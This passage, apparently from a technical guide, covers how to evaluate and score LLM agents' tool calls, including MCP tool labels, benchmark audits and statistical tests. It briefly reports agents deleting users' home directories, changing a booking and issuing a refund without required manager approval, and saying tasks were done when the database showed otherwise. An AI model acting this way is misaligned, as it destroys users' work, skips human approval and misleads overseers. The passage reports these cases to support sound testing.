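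Model developers have begun to publish results of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids accidentally destroying data. *GPT-5.5* (2026), an analysis of the model's launch, reports that the model's score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.86 to 0.90. Its score for undoing its own changes without damaging the user's work rose from 0.18 to 0.52, so this task remained difficult. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests.

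The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI had acknowledged "a handful" of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Users had given the model full access without a sandbox, and it mistakenly wiped their entire home directories while trying to overwrite a variable for a temporary directory. Nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many people used the model this way, but testers should assume that such a mistake is possible and keep the test environment isolated from anything valuable.

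### Why a read-only label doesn't prevent writes

MCP's optional labels can help a harness decide which calls need the user's approval. In March 2026, a post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explained the four labels and their default values:

| Label | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
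| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It interacts with outside systems or people | True |

By default, a tool with no labels is treated as the most dangerous kind, and more than half of the tools in Afsar's sample have no labels. However, harnesses vary in how strictly they apply these defaults. A typical harness might automatically run a read-only tool from a trusted server but ask the user before running a destructive one.

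In the billing example, `list_invoices` is read-only and `cancel_invoice` is destructive. `send_reminder` is less clear-cut. It sends an email and deletes nothing, so its developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false. A harness that asks for approval only before destructive calls would then send the email without asking, even though nobody can take it back. A payment tool could have the same problem.

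The labels are only hints, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files when the model calls it. The label can make this more dangerous, because a harness that trusts it may skip the confirmation. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends relying on firm controls, such as a sandbox or network restrictions, where safety depends on the outcome. For `list_invoices`, the simplest control is a database account without write permission.

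To check the label, a tester can call each tool labeled read-only on a copy of the database and look for changes. To check the harness, they can ask the agent to cancel one of Acme's invoices and confirm that the call waits for approval.

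## Scoring a run: the calls, the final state and the answer

When a run ends, the tester has the model's calls, a database that may have changed, and an answer to the user. The verdict can depend on which of these the tester scores. In the Acme run, the model called `list_invoices` with the right customer and date, but misread cents as dollars and reported $125,000 instead of $1,250. The table shows how five scoring methods would grade that run.

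| Method | What it compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Call structure | The tool's name and inputs with a key | Pass |
| Call sequence | The order of the calls with an expected list | Pass |
| Final state | The database with its expected contents | Pass, because nothing changed |
| Answer | $125,000 with $1,250 | Fail |
| LLM judge | The trace with written criteria | Depends on whether the judge has the correct total |

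### Matching the calls

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the best-known test of call structure. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. A program converts each call into an abstract syntax tree, which splits the code into its parts, here the function's name, the parameters and their values. It then compares these parts with a key, which can list several acceptable values for a parameter. Spacing and the order of named parameters make no difference. Because the program doesn't have to run the tools, the method can cover thousands of functions.

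For the Acme question, the key might be a call to `list_invoices` with "C-1042" and "2026-10-01". This would catch a model that passed "Acme" instead of the ID, but not one that misread the result. The key can also be wrong. Huang found a key in BFCL that requires an input missing from the tool's published schema.

BFCL v4 covers web search, memory and format handling as well as call structure, according to EvalScope, a software package that runs the benchmark. In multi-turn tasks, BFCL also compares the state of simulated systems with the expected state. Search and memory make up 40% of the total score, multi-turn conversations 30%, single-turn requests 20%, and requests for which the model shouldn't call any of the offered tools 10%. The category scores are therefore a better measure than the total of how well a model fills in a tool's inputs.

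A tester can also compare the sequence of calls with an expected one, but this risks failing valid approaches. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of an agent that changes a hotel booking correctly but would fail because it read the support ticket first or repeated a lookup. A sequence check makes sense only where the order itself is required, such as getting a manager's approval before making a refund.

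### Checking the final state

A final-state check examines the records an agent leaves behind, regardless of which calls it made. τ-bench (2024) applies this to customer service. An agent talks to a simulated user, follows a written policy and calls tools that can change orders or bookings. The scoring program then calculates a hash, a short code derived from the contents of the whole database, and compares it with the hash of the expected database. A difference in a single field changes the hash. The 2025 version, τ²-bench, also lets the simulated user act on the environment it shares with the agent. It combines the database check with checks on the agent's actions and on what the agent told the user.

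Microsoft gives an example of a failure that this method catches. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room, and the agent says it has added the request, but the booking's `special_requests` field is still empty. Someone reading only the conversation might pass the run.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes the opposite failure. A traveller wants to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. This was true, but the booking should not have changed before a manager approved it.

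Both examples come from ThinkingBox, Microsoft's software for running and scoring agents. Kundu (2026) presented it on the Hugging Face website in October, in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) give the detailed results in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.5% of its runs.

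Each task has *m* checks, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>m</sub>, and each check scores 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The verdict *V* is their product:

*V* = *c*<sub>1</sub> × *c*<sub>2</sub> × … × *c*<sub>m</sub>

A run therefore fails if it fails any one check. To see what weaker checks would miss, Li and colleagues counted how many of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models showed outward signs of success.

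| Signs of success | Share of failed runs (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent ended normally, with a final message that asked no question | 84.86 |
| It had also made at least one call to a tool that changes data | 80.88 |
| The last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.24 |

A tester who looked only for these signs would have passed two-thirds of the failed runs. In the database comparison, 77.61% of the failed runs had a wrong value, 43.30% had an unwanted extra record or change, and 25.36% were missing a record or change. Some runs had more than one of these faults.

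The 12 models failed 66% of their runs overall, so the figures include many runs by weak models and may not hold for the best ones. The test also accepts only one final database for each task. The researchers excluded tasks with several defensible outcomes and reviewed the rest by hand, but if they overlooked an acceptable alternative, a good run would count as a failure.

The simulated user, rather than the agent, may have caused some failures. An automatic review found that 6.33% of the simulated user's follow-up messages contained something the task didn't support. Two people who checked a sample confirmed these labels less often than the review's other labels, so the true rate may be lower.

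Li and colleagues also count a run as failed if the model's provider returns an error. A version described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* reports such infrastructure failures separately. This is better for testing a tool's description, because a provider's outage has nothing to do with the description's wording.

A final-state check's main weakness is that it doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, nothing checks the final message, so an agent can make the right change, misreport it and still pass. With a tool that only reads data, the final message is the whole result. A call to `list_invoices` leaves the database unchanged, so an agent would pass a final-state check whether it answered $1,250, $125,000 or nothing.

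### Checking the answer

When a question has a known answer, the obvious check is to compare the model's answer with it. Anthropic warns against checks that reject a correct answer because of its formatting, punctuation or phrasing. For the Acme question, "$1,250", "1250 dollars" and "USD 1,250.00" should all pass.

Loosening the check can let wrong answers through. Suppose the program removes commas from the reply and searches it for "1250". A wrong answer of "$125,000" becomes "$125000", which contains "1250", so the run passes. A safer program extracts the complete number and compares its value with the correct total. It also has to identify which number in the reply is the total, because a helpful reply might also mention the amounts of individual invoices.

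Anthropic recommends telling the agent to put its response in a structured block during tests, which makes the total easy to find. But this changes the system prompt, and the wording of the block can affect the result. A field named `total_in_dollars` is more likely than a plain `total` to make the model check the unit, which would hide the mistake the test is meant to find.

### Using an LLM judge

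Some requirements have no single correct value or wording. In Microsoft's quiet-room task, the agent must also tell the guest that the request is subject to availability, which it could phrase in many ways. The test checks the booking in the database and uses an LLM judge only to decide whether the reply includes this warning, which leaves little room for interpretation.

If a tester instead asks a judge whether a whole run succeeded, the judge needs a description of success. A judge without the correct total for Acme would probably pass the run, because the 125000 in the tool's result matches the $125,000 in the answer and the judge has no more information about the unit than the model did. A judge given the correct total should fail the run, but a simple numerical comparison would do the same with less computation.

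Criteria written by a language model add another source of error. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) examines LiveMCPBench, which tests agents on a large collection of MCP tools. By default, the benchmark's scoring software uses a language model first to list key points for the task, and then, in a separate request, to grade the run against them. The software generates a new list each time, so two identical runs can be graded against different criteria. Each task also has human-written notes, but the software uses them only if it fails to generate a list. When the researchers ran the same set-up 23 times, its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the agent's behaviour also varied.

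### An audit of four benchmarks

In the same paper, published in July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues checked how often benchmark verdicts match those of human experts. They took 496 tasks from BFCL v4, τ²-bench, LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, another benchmark of MCP tools. Three experts read the complete traces and decided whether each agent had done what the user wanted. The experts disagreed with the benchmark on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

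| Benchmark | Scoring method | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Database comparison and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge that compares the answer with reference claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5 |
| BFCL v4 | Call structure and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0 |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge with generated key points | 95 | 29 | 30.5 |

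Neither approach was clearly better. BFCL's fixed rules disagreed with the experts more often than MCP-Atlas's judge but less often than LiveMCPBench's. The τ²-bench runs used Kimi-K2.6, while the others used MiniMax-M2.7, so some of the differences in the table may come from the agents' behaviour.

The experts' verdicts also deserve some caution. The review took 89 hours of work, or about 10.8 minutes per task, so if all three experts read every trace, each spent less than four minutes on it on average. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before resolving their differences, or whether they could see the benchmark's verdict while judging.

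In one disagreement, a user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It made all five expected tool calls, and the final database was right. But the scoring program searched the reply for "1628", a total that included flights the user was cancelling, and failed the run. A more flexible comparison wouldn't have helped, because the expected answer was wrong.

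The paper lists this case among τ²-bench's retail tasks, although it is clearly about airline reservations. The mislabeling doesn't affect the arithmetic, which is easy to check, but it makes it unclear which tasks the 112 include.

The opposite error occurred when a user asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool, and the benchmark passed the run, but the experts counted it as a failure. The expected database contained no returns, and no other check required one, so doing nothing produced the expected final state. The paper doesn't explain why the expected database had no returns. If the shop's policy ruled them out, the transfer may have been reasonable.

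Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-bench, eight were good runs that the benchmark marked as failures and three were bad runs that it passed. These errors partly cancel out in the total score, which was five tasks too low. But a developer who reads individual failures to decide how to change a tool's description would find eight that suggest problems that didn't exist.

Many of BFCL's scoring errors came from comparing too much of the final state. A run could fail because of a difference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. Some runs ended before the agent could correct itself. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, BFCL failed 25 runs and labeled 20 of them as state mismatches. That label covered both harmless differences and actions the agent had left out, so a tester had to read the traces to tell them apart.

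### Separate scores, with limits on the judge

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose replacing the single verdict with three scores:

**c** = (*C*<sub>tool</sub>, *C*<sub>task</sub>, *C*<sub>outcome</sub>)

The three scores cover whether the agent called its tools correctly, whether it completed the task, and whether the outcome passes verification. Separate scores make a failure easier to locate. For example, an agent that calls the correct return tool but gets an error would score well on the first and badly on the other two. The paper doesn't clearly distinguish completing a task from verifying its outcome. For a read-only tool such as `list_invoices`, the outcome score has to depend on whether the value in the answer is correct, or the $125,000 run would still pass.

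The team built a benchmark called Tool-Veritas to test the approach. After each turn, fixed checks examine the test environment, for instance to confirm that a file exists or that a calendar contains a new event. An LLM judge assesses only what these checks can't cover, such as whether the agent explained itself adequately. It can't override a failed check, so a well-written message can't earn a pass for a change that never happened. If a call fails, the agent may read the error and try again, and the benchmark records success on the first attempt separately from success after a correction.

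Six models each attempted 70 tasks. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of expert reviewers on 401 of the 420 runs, or 95.5%. The other 19 runs were scored as failures by the benchmark but passed by the experts.

This is encouraging, but the team that designed Tool-Veritas also ran the comparison, and it used different tasks and mostly different models from the audit. The researchers say it isn't a controlled comparison with the other four benchmarks. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a program that passed every run would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time. They also passed about a quarter of the 74 runs that Tool-Veritas failed.

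Even with this level of agreement, scoring errors can change a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 66 tasks according to both the benchmark and the experts. MiniMax-M3 passed 62 according to the benchmark and 66 according to the experts, so Claude's four-task lead on the benchmark was entirely due to scoring. A developer comparing two tool descriptions could also rank them wrongly if one wording led the model to a valid approach that the checks didn't recognise.

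The best way to score a `list_invoices` run is to compare the total with the correct value, confirm that the database hasn't changed, and record the calls for later diagnosis. A judge is useful only for the few requests where the reply's meaning matters, such as one where the agent should admit that it can't send a reminder. Reading some passed and failed traces by hand will show whether these checks work as intended.

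### Calls, tokens, errors and time

A model can give equally accurate answers with two different tool descriptions but use very different amounts of time and computation. Anthropic recommends recording the number of tool calls, the tokens used, the tool errors, and the time taken by each call and task. Tokens are the small units of text in which providers measure a model's input and output. Many redundant calls may mean the tool returns too little data at a time, while many errors about invalid inputs may mean its description needs to be clearer.

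These figures are useful only alongside a measure of correctness. The run that ended in $125,000 was quick, cheap and free of errors. In ThinkingBox, MiniMax-M2.5 had the fewest calls (5.56 per run) and the fewest tool errors (0.99 per run) of the 18 models, but it passed only 0.19% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra averaged 11.47 calls and 2.10 errors, and passed 58.31%.

Token counts can differ greatly between models that do about equally well. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 80.7% and used roughly 287,000 tokens per run (about 25,400 per turn over 11.3 turns), while GPT-5.4 passed 76.3% and used about 115,000 per run. Providers divide text into tokens differently and charge different prices, so a developer choosing between models should also compare what the runs cost. Token counts are a fair way to compare two descriptions tested on the same model.

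Counting calls can also explain why a model that responds faster takes longer to finish a task. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) reports a trial at the company Funnel that randomly assigned users' tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 took 7.8 seconds per model call and Opus took 18.1, but GLM-5.2 took 14% longer to finish a task. It made 19 tool calls on average, compared with 11 for Opus.

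In one run, GLM-5.2 kept repeating the same database query to try to get more rows from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview. Every call succeeded, so counting errors would not have revealed the problem. Catovic recommends making clear whether a result is a preview or complete, and having the harness detect repeated calls. The post doesn't compare the accuracy of the two models' answers.

Huang's SPRING-5 benchmark combines correctness and calls in one number:

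cost index = charged calls / ideal calls

A correct run counts as the number of calls it made, and a wrong run counts as all 25 allowed calls. The index divides the total count by the number of calls the ideal routes would take, so a perfect score is 1. For example, suppose the ideal route to the Acme total is two calls, a customer search followed by `list_invoices`. If one run makes three calls and correctly answers $1,250, and another makes two calls and wrongly answers $125,000, the index is (3 + 25) / (2 + 2) = 7.

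The fixed penalty for a wrong run keeps an agent from improving its score by giving up. If a wrong run were scored only on the number of calls it made, an agent that quit after two calls would score better than one that solved the task in six. Leaving out wrong runs would create a different bias, because an agent that solved the hardest tasks would seem less efficient than one that failed them.

The disadvantage is that wrong answers make up most of the total. In Huang's results, they accounted for 93% to 97% of the charged calls, so the index is largely the success rate on another scale. He therefore also reports a matched cost, which is the average number of calls in successful runs on tasks solved at least once with every version of the description. The two measures ranked the methods for rewriting descriptions differently. A developer who wants to know whether a new description saves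 calls should use the matched cost and report the success rate separately.

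## Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose a developer adds "Amounts are in cents" to the description of `list_invoices`, and the test score goes up. The new sentence may have helped, but the score could also have risen by chance. A model can handle the same request differently each time, so scores vary even when nobody has edited anything.

### Why one run proves little

A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured the effect on coding agents' scores in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

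At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token, but the scores still varied from run to run. Tiny rounding differences in the computation can change a token, and every later token depends on the earlier ones. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the second it looked through a whole directory and solved the task.

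Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0, but only 20.4% at 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to get steadier scores. Running each task several times at the production temperature is better.

Repeated runs help only up to a point. If a test has *n* tasks and runs each one *K* times, the variance of its average score is

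(*V*<sub>tasks</sub> + *V*<sub>runs</sub> / *K*) / *n*.

*V*<sub>tasks</sub> measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and *V*<sub>runs</sub> measures how much a task's result changes from run to run. Repeating tasks reduces only *V*<sub>runs</sub>. In Miller's example, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Running each task twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, a developer gains more by writing new tasks than by running the same ones again.

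### Passing at least once and passing every time

Suppose a model passes a task with probability *p*, and its runs are independent. Then over *k* runs:

probability of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

probability of passing every time = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

Pass@k is the probability that a model passes at least one of *k* attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it passes all of them. If attempts are independent and each passes with probability *p* = 0.9, then at *k* = 8 at least one pass is almost certain, but the probability of eight passes is only 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%.

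Pass@k is useful when someone can recognise a good result. A coding agent, for example, can make several attempts and keep one that passes the project's tests. But a user who receives a wrong answer with no sign of error, such as $125,000 for Acme, has no reason to try again. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where the agent has to be right every time, and a billing tool needs the same reliability.

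Eight passes in a row are also weaker evidence than they look. A model that passes 90% of the time will often do this, and even one that passes 69% of the time will do it about one time in 20.

The formulas apply to a single task, so a developer can't get a whole test's pass^k by raising its average score to the power *k*. Three of the models that Li and colleagues ran 20 times on each ThinkingBox task show why:

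| Model | Average pass rate (%) | Tasks passed at least once (%) | Tasks passed all 20 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 |

GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 58.3%. If it had that same chance of passing every task, it would pass about 0.002% of them 20 times in a row. It actually did so on 45.6%, because it passed many tasks every time and failed many others every time. Kimi-K3 had nearly the same average, but it solved almost every task occasionally and few consistently. A company choosing between the two on average score alone would miss this difference.

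The last column counts only perfect records. Li and colleagues estimate pass^20 by raising each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power, which gives partial credit to a task passed 19 times. Their method increases Kimi-K3's figure to 17.6%. It tends to overestimate reliability, but it can still distinguish models on hard tasks, where perfect records are rare.

### The same benchmark 23 times

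Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on the same 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times, with the same settings, and recorded scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The mean was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs would differ by ten points or more about one time in five. A developer who edited a tool's description between two such runs could easily mistake a chance increase for an improvement.

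This spread mixes variation in the model with variation in the scoring, since the LLM judge used new criteria each time and could score the same borderline run differently. To measure the judge's share, the researchers would have had to grade the same saved traces repeatedly, first with fixed criteria and then with new criteria each time. Without that experiment, we can't tell how much a better scoring method would reduce the spread.

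The spread is large even for a test of 95 tasks. If the model had a 69.4% chance of passing each task in each run, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score across runs would be 4.7 points. Scores usually vary less than that, because most tests include some tasks the model nearly always passes and others it nearly always fails.

A developer can use the standard deviation to estimate how many runs a comparison needs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points in their coding tests. With that much variation, each version needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. By the same calculation, detecting a five-point improvement on LiveMCPBench would take about 19 runs of each version. These run counts account only for random variation between runs, so the result might not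 hold for a different set of tasks.

### Comparing two descriptions task by task

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new description on the same 50 tasks, running each task once with each description. The old description passes 41 tasks and the new one passes 45, a gain of eight percentage points. The results break down as follows:

| | New description passes | New description fails |
|---|---|---|
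| Old description passes | 39 | 2 |
| Old description fails | 6 | 3 |

The 42 tasks with the same result both times don't favour either description. The other eight consist of six that the new description fixed and two that it broke. If the descriptions were equally good, each of the eight would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as six to two, in either direction. There is one way to have no breaks among eight tasks, eight ways to have one and 28 ways to have two, so

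*p* = 2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 2<sup>8</sup> = 74 / 256 ≈ 0.29.

Two equally good descriptions would therefore produce a split this uneven about 29% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that probability is below 5%, so this test doesn't establish that the new description is better. It doesn't rule out an improvement either, because the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about 19.

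If the developer tested the old description twice, some results would still change. With a 90% success rate on each task, the two runs would differ on about nine of the 50 tasks (50 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Eight changed results are therefore not evidence that the new wording had any effect.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) also explains the test in terms of fixes and breaks. Many statistics programs approximate the test, but *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) recommends the exact version when fewer than about 25 results change. Most evaluations of a single tool will have fewer changed results than that.

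If the new description broke no tasks, it would have to fix at least six for the difference to be significant (*p* ≈ 0.03). A large improvement would easily exceed that. If stating the unit fixed 12 tasks and broke none, *p* would be about 0.0005. So the 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic recommends can be enough at first, when changes to an agent often have large effects.

Smaller effects need more tasks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a standard formula for the number required. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain *g*, when a share *d* of the results changes, it comes to

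*N* ≈ 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*².

In the example, *d* is 0.16 and *g* is 0.08, so the developer would need about 190 tasks. Comparing the two totals as if they came from different tasks would require more tasks. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that this unpaired method typically needed about twice as many questions as the paired one.

The developer could also run each task several times, but running 50 tasks ten times doesn't produce 500 independent comparisons. The developer should instead calculate each task's pass rate under both descriptions, take the difference, and treat the 50 differences as the data. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect the limits of their authority, similarly warns that pooling results from several models on the same scenarios makes the *p*-value too small.

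### Why tasks that share a tool belong together

A similar problem arises when a test covers several tools. If the description of `list_invoices` omits the unit, every task that asks for a total may fail for that one reason, and ten such failures would be evidence of only one defect.

This affects the margin of error. A common way to calculate it is the bootstrap. A program draws results at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, and then calculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. If the program draws individual tasks, it treats the ten failures as independent, so the interval comes out too narrow. A cluster bootstrap instead draws whole tools, each with all of its tasks.

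Accounting for related questions can make the margin of error much wider. Miller found that the margin of error for a reading test with several questions per passage tripled when the calculation grouped the questions by passage. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were too small for the test to detect reliably, and grouping the questions by subject raised that number to six.

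A developer who tests only `list_invoices` cannot run a cluster bootstrap over tools, and the result applies only to that tool. The tasks may still form groups. For example, five wordings of the question about Acme's bills should stay in one group because they all depend on the same distinction between issue and due dates.

### How SPRING-5 measures a description

SPRING-5, the November 2026 benchmark in which about half of the wrong answers were silent, tests whether better descriptions improve an agent's work. It has 20 tools and 344 tasks. Huang wrote the materials for each tool by hand:

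- a degraded description with one planted defect
- an honest description that states the missing rule
- code that gives the same result whenever the model makes the same call
- tasks with correct answers and the ideal number of calls

A program that rewrites tool descriptions starts from the degraded description and has no access to the honest one. It can learn from half of the tasks, and the other half are held out for scoring. It may change the text but not add, remove or rename inputs.

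Huang chose the 20 tools from 100 candidates, favouring rules that a competent engineer wouldn't guess. In nine tools, the defect hides what the result means, as with `list_invoices` and its cents. Five tools have an undocumented link between inputs, four have an unusual convention for a value, and two have a limit on how the caller may use them. Two other engineers reviewed all 20 with Huang to check that the rules were hard to guess and that the honest descriptions didn't give away the answers.

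Two of the tools are identical except that only one has an error message with instructions for proceeding after a rejected call. With the weaker of the two GPT-5.6 models, their cost indices were 11.6 and 25.0, so a helpful error message can partly make up for a poor description.

The cost index is the number of calls counted divided by the ideal number, counting each wrong run as the full 25 calls. A perfect score is 1. The weaker model scored between 13 and 14 with the degraded descriptions, and 1.2 in one of the runs with the accurate ones.

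Most of this large apparent saving in calls comes from getting more answers right, as Huang acknowledges. With the degraded descriptions, the weaker model was wrong in about 60% of its runs, which adds 15 charged calls per run on average (0.6 × 25). Its correct runs add less than one. The index and the success rate agreed on all 20 tools about whether a change had helped.

The reduction in calls is much smaller when only correct runs are counted. On 60 tasks that every rewriting method solved, the model needed 1.43 calls per correct answer with the degraded descriptions and 1.02 with the honest ones. Good descriptions reduced the number of calls, but their main benefit was more correct answers.

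### Three checks on the benchmark

A benchmark can be faulty, so Huang checked whether the honest descriptions led to the ideal number of calls. If an agent fails even with a good description, the task is measuring something else. The weaker model missed the ideal in at least one run for six tools, but only with `event_count` did it miss every time, making up to 1.46 times the ideal number of calls. That tool's honest description mentions an unnecessary confirming call, which the model made about half the time. The other misses came from tools whose ideal number of calls is small, where one unfinished run can greatly inflate the index.

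An earlier benchmark, SPRING-2, failed this check. With its honest descriptions, the agent incurred 3.43 times the ideal cost and completed only 51 of 60 tasks. One automatic rewriting method did better than the honest descriptions. Huang dropped SPRING-2 from the study because a benchmark can't show how close a rewrite comes to the best possible result if its supposed best can be beaten.

Next, Huang measured how much the scores differ when the text is identical. He collected repeated runs of the degraded descriptions, divided them into separate groups and compared the groups' costs for each tool. With the weaker model, 95% of the cost ratios between groups fell between 0.64 and 1.56. If a cost reduction of more than 10% counts as a win and an increase of more than 5% counts as a harm, 11.9% of these comparisons were false wins and 19.0% were false harms. The stronger model was only a little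 steadier, with 9.2% false wins.

Huang's first estimate of this noise used only the tools that no rewriting method had edited, because their descriptions were already identical. For the stronger model, this produced no false wins. But only 11 of the 20 tools qualified, and their results varied much less than those of the nine that had attracted attention and been edited. Running the old description twice on every tool is safer. If the old description of `list_invoices` scores 41 the first time and 44 the second, a score of 45 for the new one is weak evidence of an improvement.

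The last check is for tools that a model can already use correctly with the degraded description. Huang flags any tool whose cost is below 1.35 times the ideal. With the stronger model, these are the four tools whose defects caused it no trouble. They leave almost no room for improvement, so they dilute the average gain. For example, if a rewrite raised the pass rate by ten points on each of the other 16 tools, the average gain across all 20 would be eight points. Huang recommends naming such tools when reporting a result.

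### What 20 tools can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Huang simulated comparisons between two rewriting methods, using the variation he had observed between tools. He measured the difference between methods in cost ratio, where a difference of 0.10 means 10% of the original cost.

| True difference in cost ratio | Chance of detecting it with 20 tools | Tools needed for an 80% chance |
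|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | About 162 |
| 0.20 | 54% | About 39 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tools. Adding tasks for the same 20 tools wouldn't solve the problem, because much of the uncertainty comes from variation in how the tools respond to a rewrite. SPRING-5 can therefore identify large differences between rewriting methods, but it can't reliably rank methods that perform about equally well.

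Low power also exaggerates the differences that a test detects. With 20 tools and this much variation, a measured difference has to be at least about 0.20 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.10, any significant result in the right direction will be at least about twice that.

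## Finding out whether the description is to blame

When a model fails a task more often than chance can explain, the tool's description is only one possible cause. The answer key may be wrong, the model may not be capable enough, another tool may have looked more suitable, or an earlier mistake may have spoiled a later step. A developer can narrow down the cause by checking the trace and the answer key, then running four experiments that each change one thing.

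### Reading the trace and checking the key

The developer should look for the first error in the trace, because later errors often follow from it. A model that chooses `list_payments` for a billing question will also report the wrong total, but better instructions about totals won't help.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) shows that a fix can fail when it targets the wrong step. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini 30 requests that were deliberately vague, distracting or contradictory. Many failures looked like wrong input values but began with the model choosing the wrong tool. Telling the model to reason carefully about the inputs left its score at 21 out of 30. In another 30 tasks, the researchers disguised the tools' names. Adding a familiar name next to each disguised one raised the score from 21 to 30. Nine tasks went from fail to pass and none went from pass to fail, which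 gives *p* ≈ 0.004 on McNemar's test.

The same researchers estimate that correcting the earliest error would have rescued 71 of 98 failed runs. Of those 98 runs, 48 had only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. The better evidence comes from 28 runs where one error seemed to have caused others. Correcting the earliest error rescued 23 of them. The other 22 runs had several independent errors, and no single correction rescued any of them.

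Some traces include the model's reasoning, which can point to a particular phrase in the description. In one case, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) kept the name of the `OrganizationMembers` tool but replaced its description with a paraphrase meant to preserve the meaning. The model then reasoned that the tool "only provides a list of members in the organization" and couldn't filter them by travel, so it didn't call the tool. A developer should still test whether the wording is to blame, since a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

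An error in the answer key can be mistaken for a poor description. Huang's scoring program once marked calls wrong for giving the year 2019 as a number, as the schema required, because the key stored it as text. Correcting this error changed the verdict on fifteen calls and raised one model's score on a set of BFCL queries from 55.1% to 59.1%. A developer who had rewritten a description in the meantime might have credited the new wording with the four-point gain.

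If two models make exactly the same call and the answer key rejects it, random variation is an unlikely explanation. The developer then has reason to suspect the key or a description that misleads both models.

### Four experiments that change one thing

| Change | If the model now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger model with the same text | A more capable model can manage with this text, perhaps by guessing what it omits | The text may lack a necessary fact, or the task may be faulty |
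| Give the same model a fuller description | The old description was probably the cause | The cause is probably elsewhere |
| Remove the other tools | The model was confusing this tool with another | The problem is in how the model uses this tool |
| Supply the correct earlier steps | An earlier mistake caused the failure | The failure begins at this step |

Each experiment needs several runs, since one changed result could be luck. In the Acme case, we would expect the model to answer $1,250 if we added "Amounts are in cents" to the description of `list_invoices`. Removing `list_payments` or supplying Acme's ID should make no difference. A stronger model might get the answer right without the added text by noticing that $125,000 is far more than Acme usually pays, but the description would still be inadequate.

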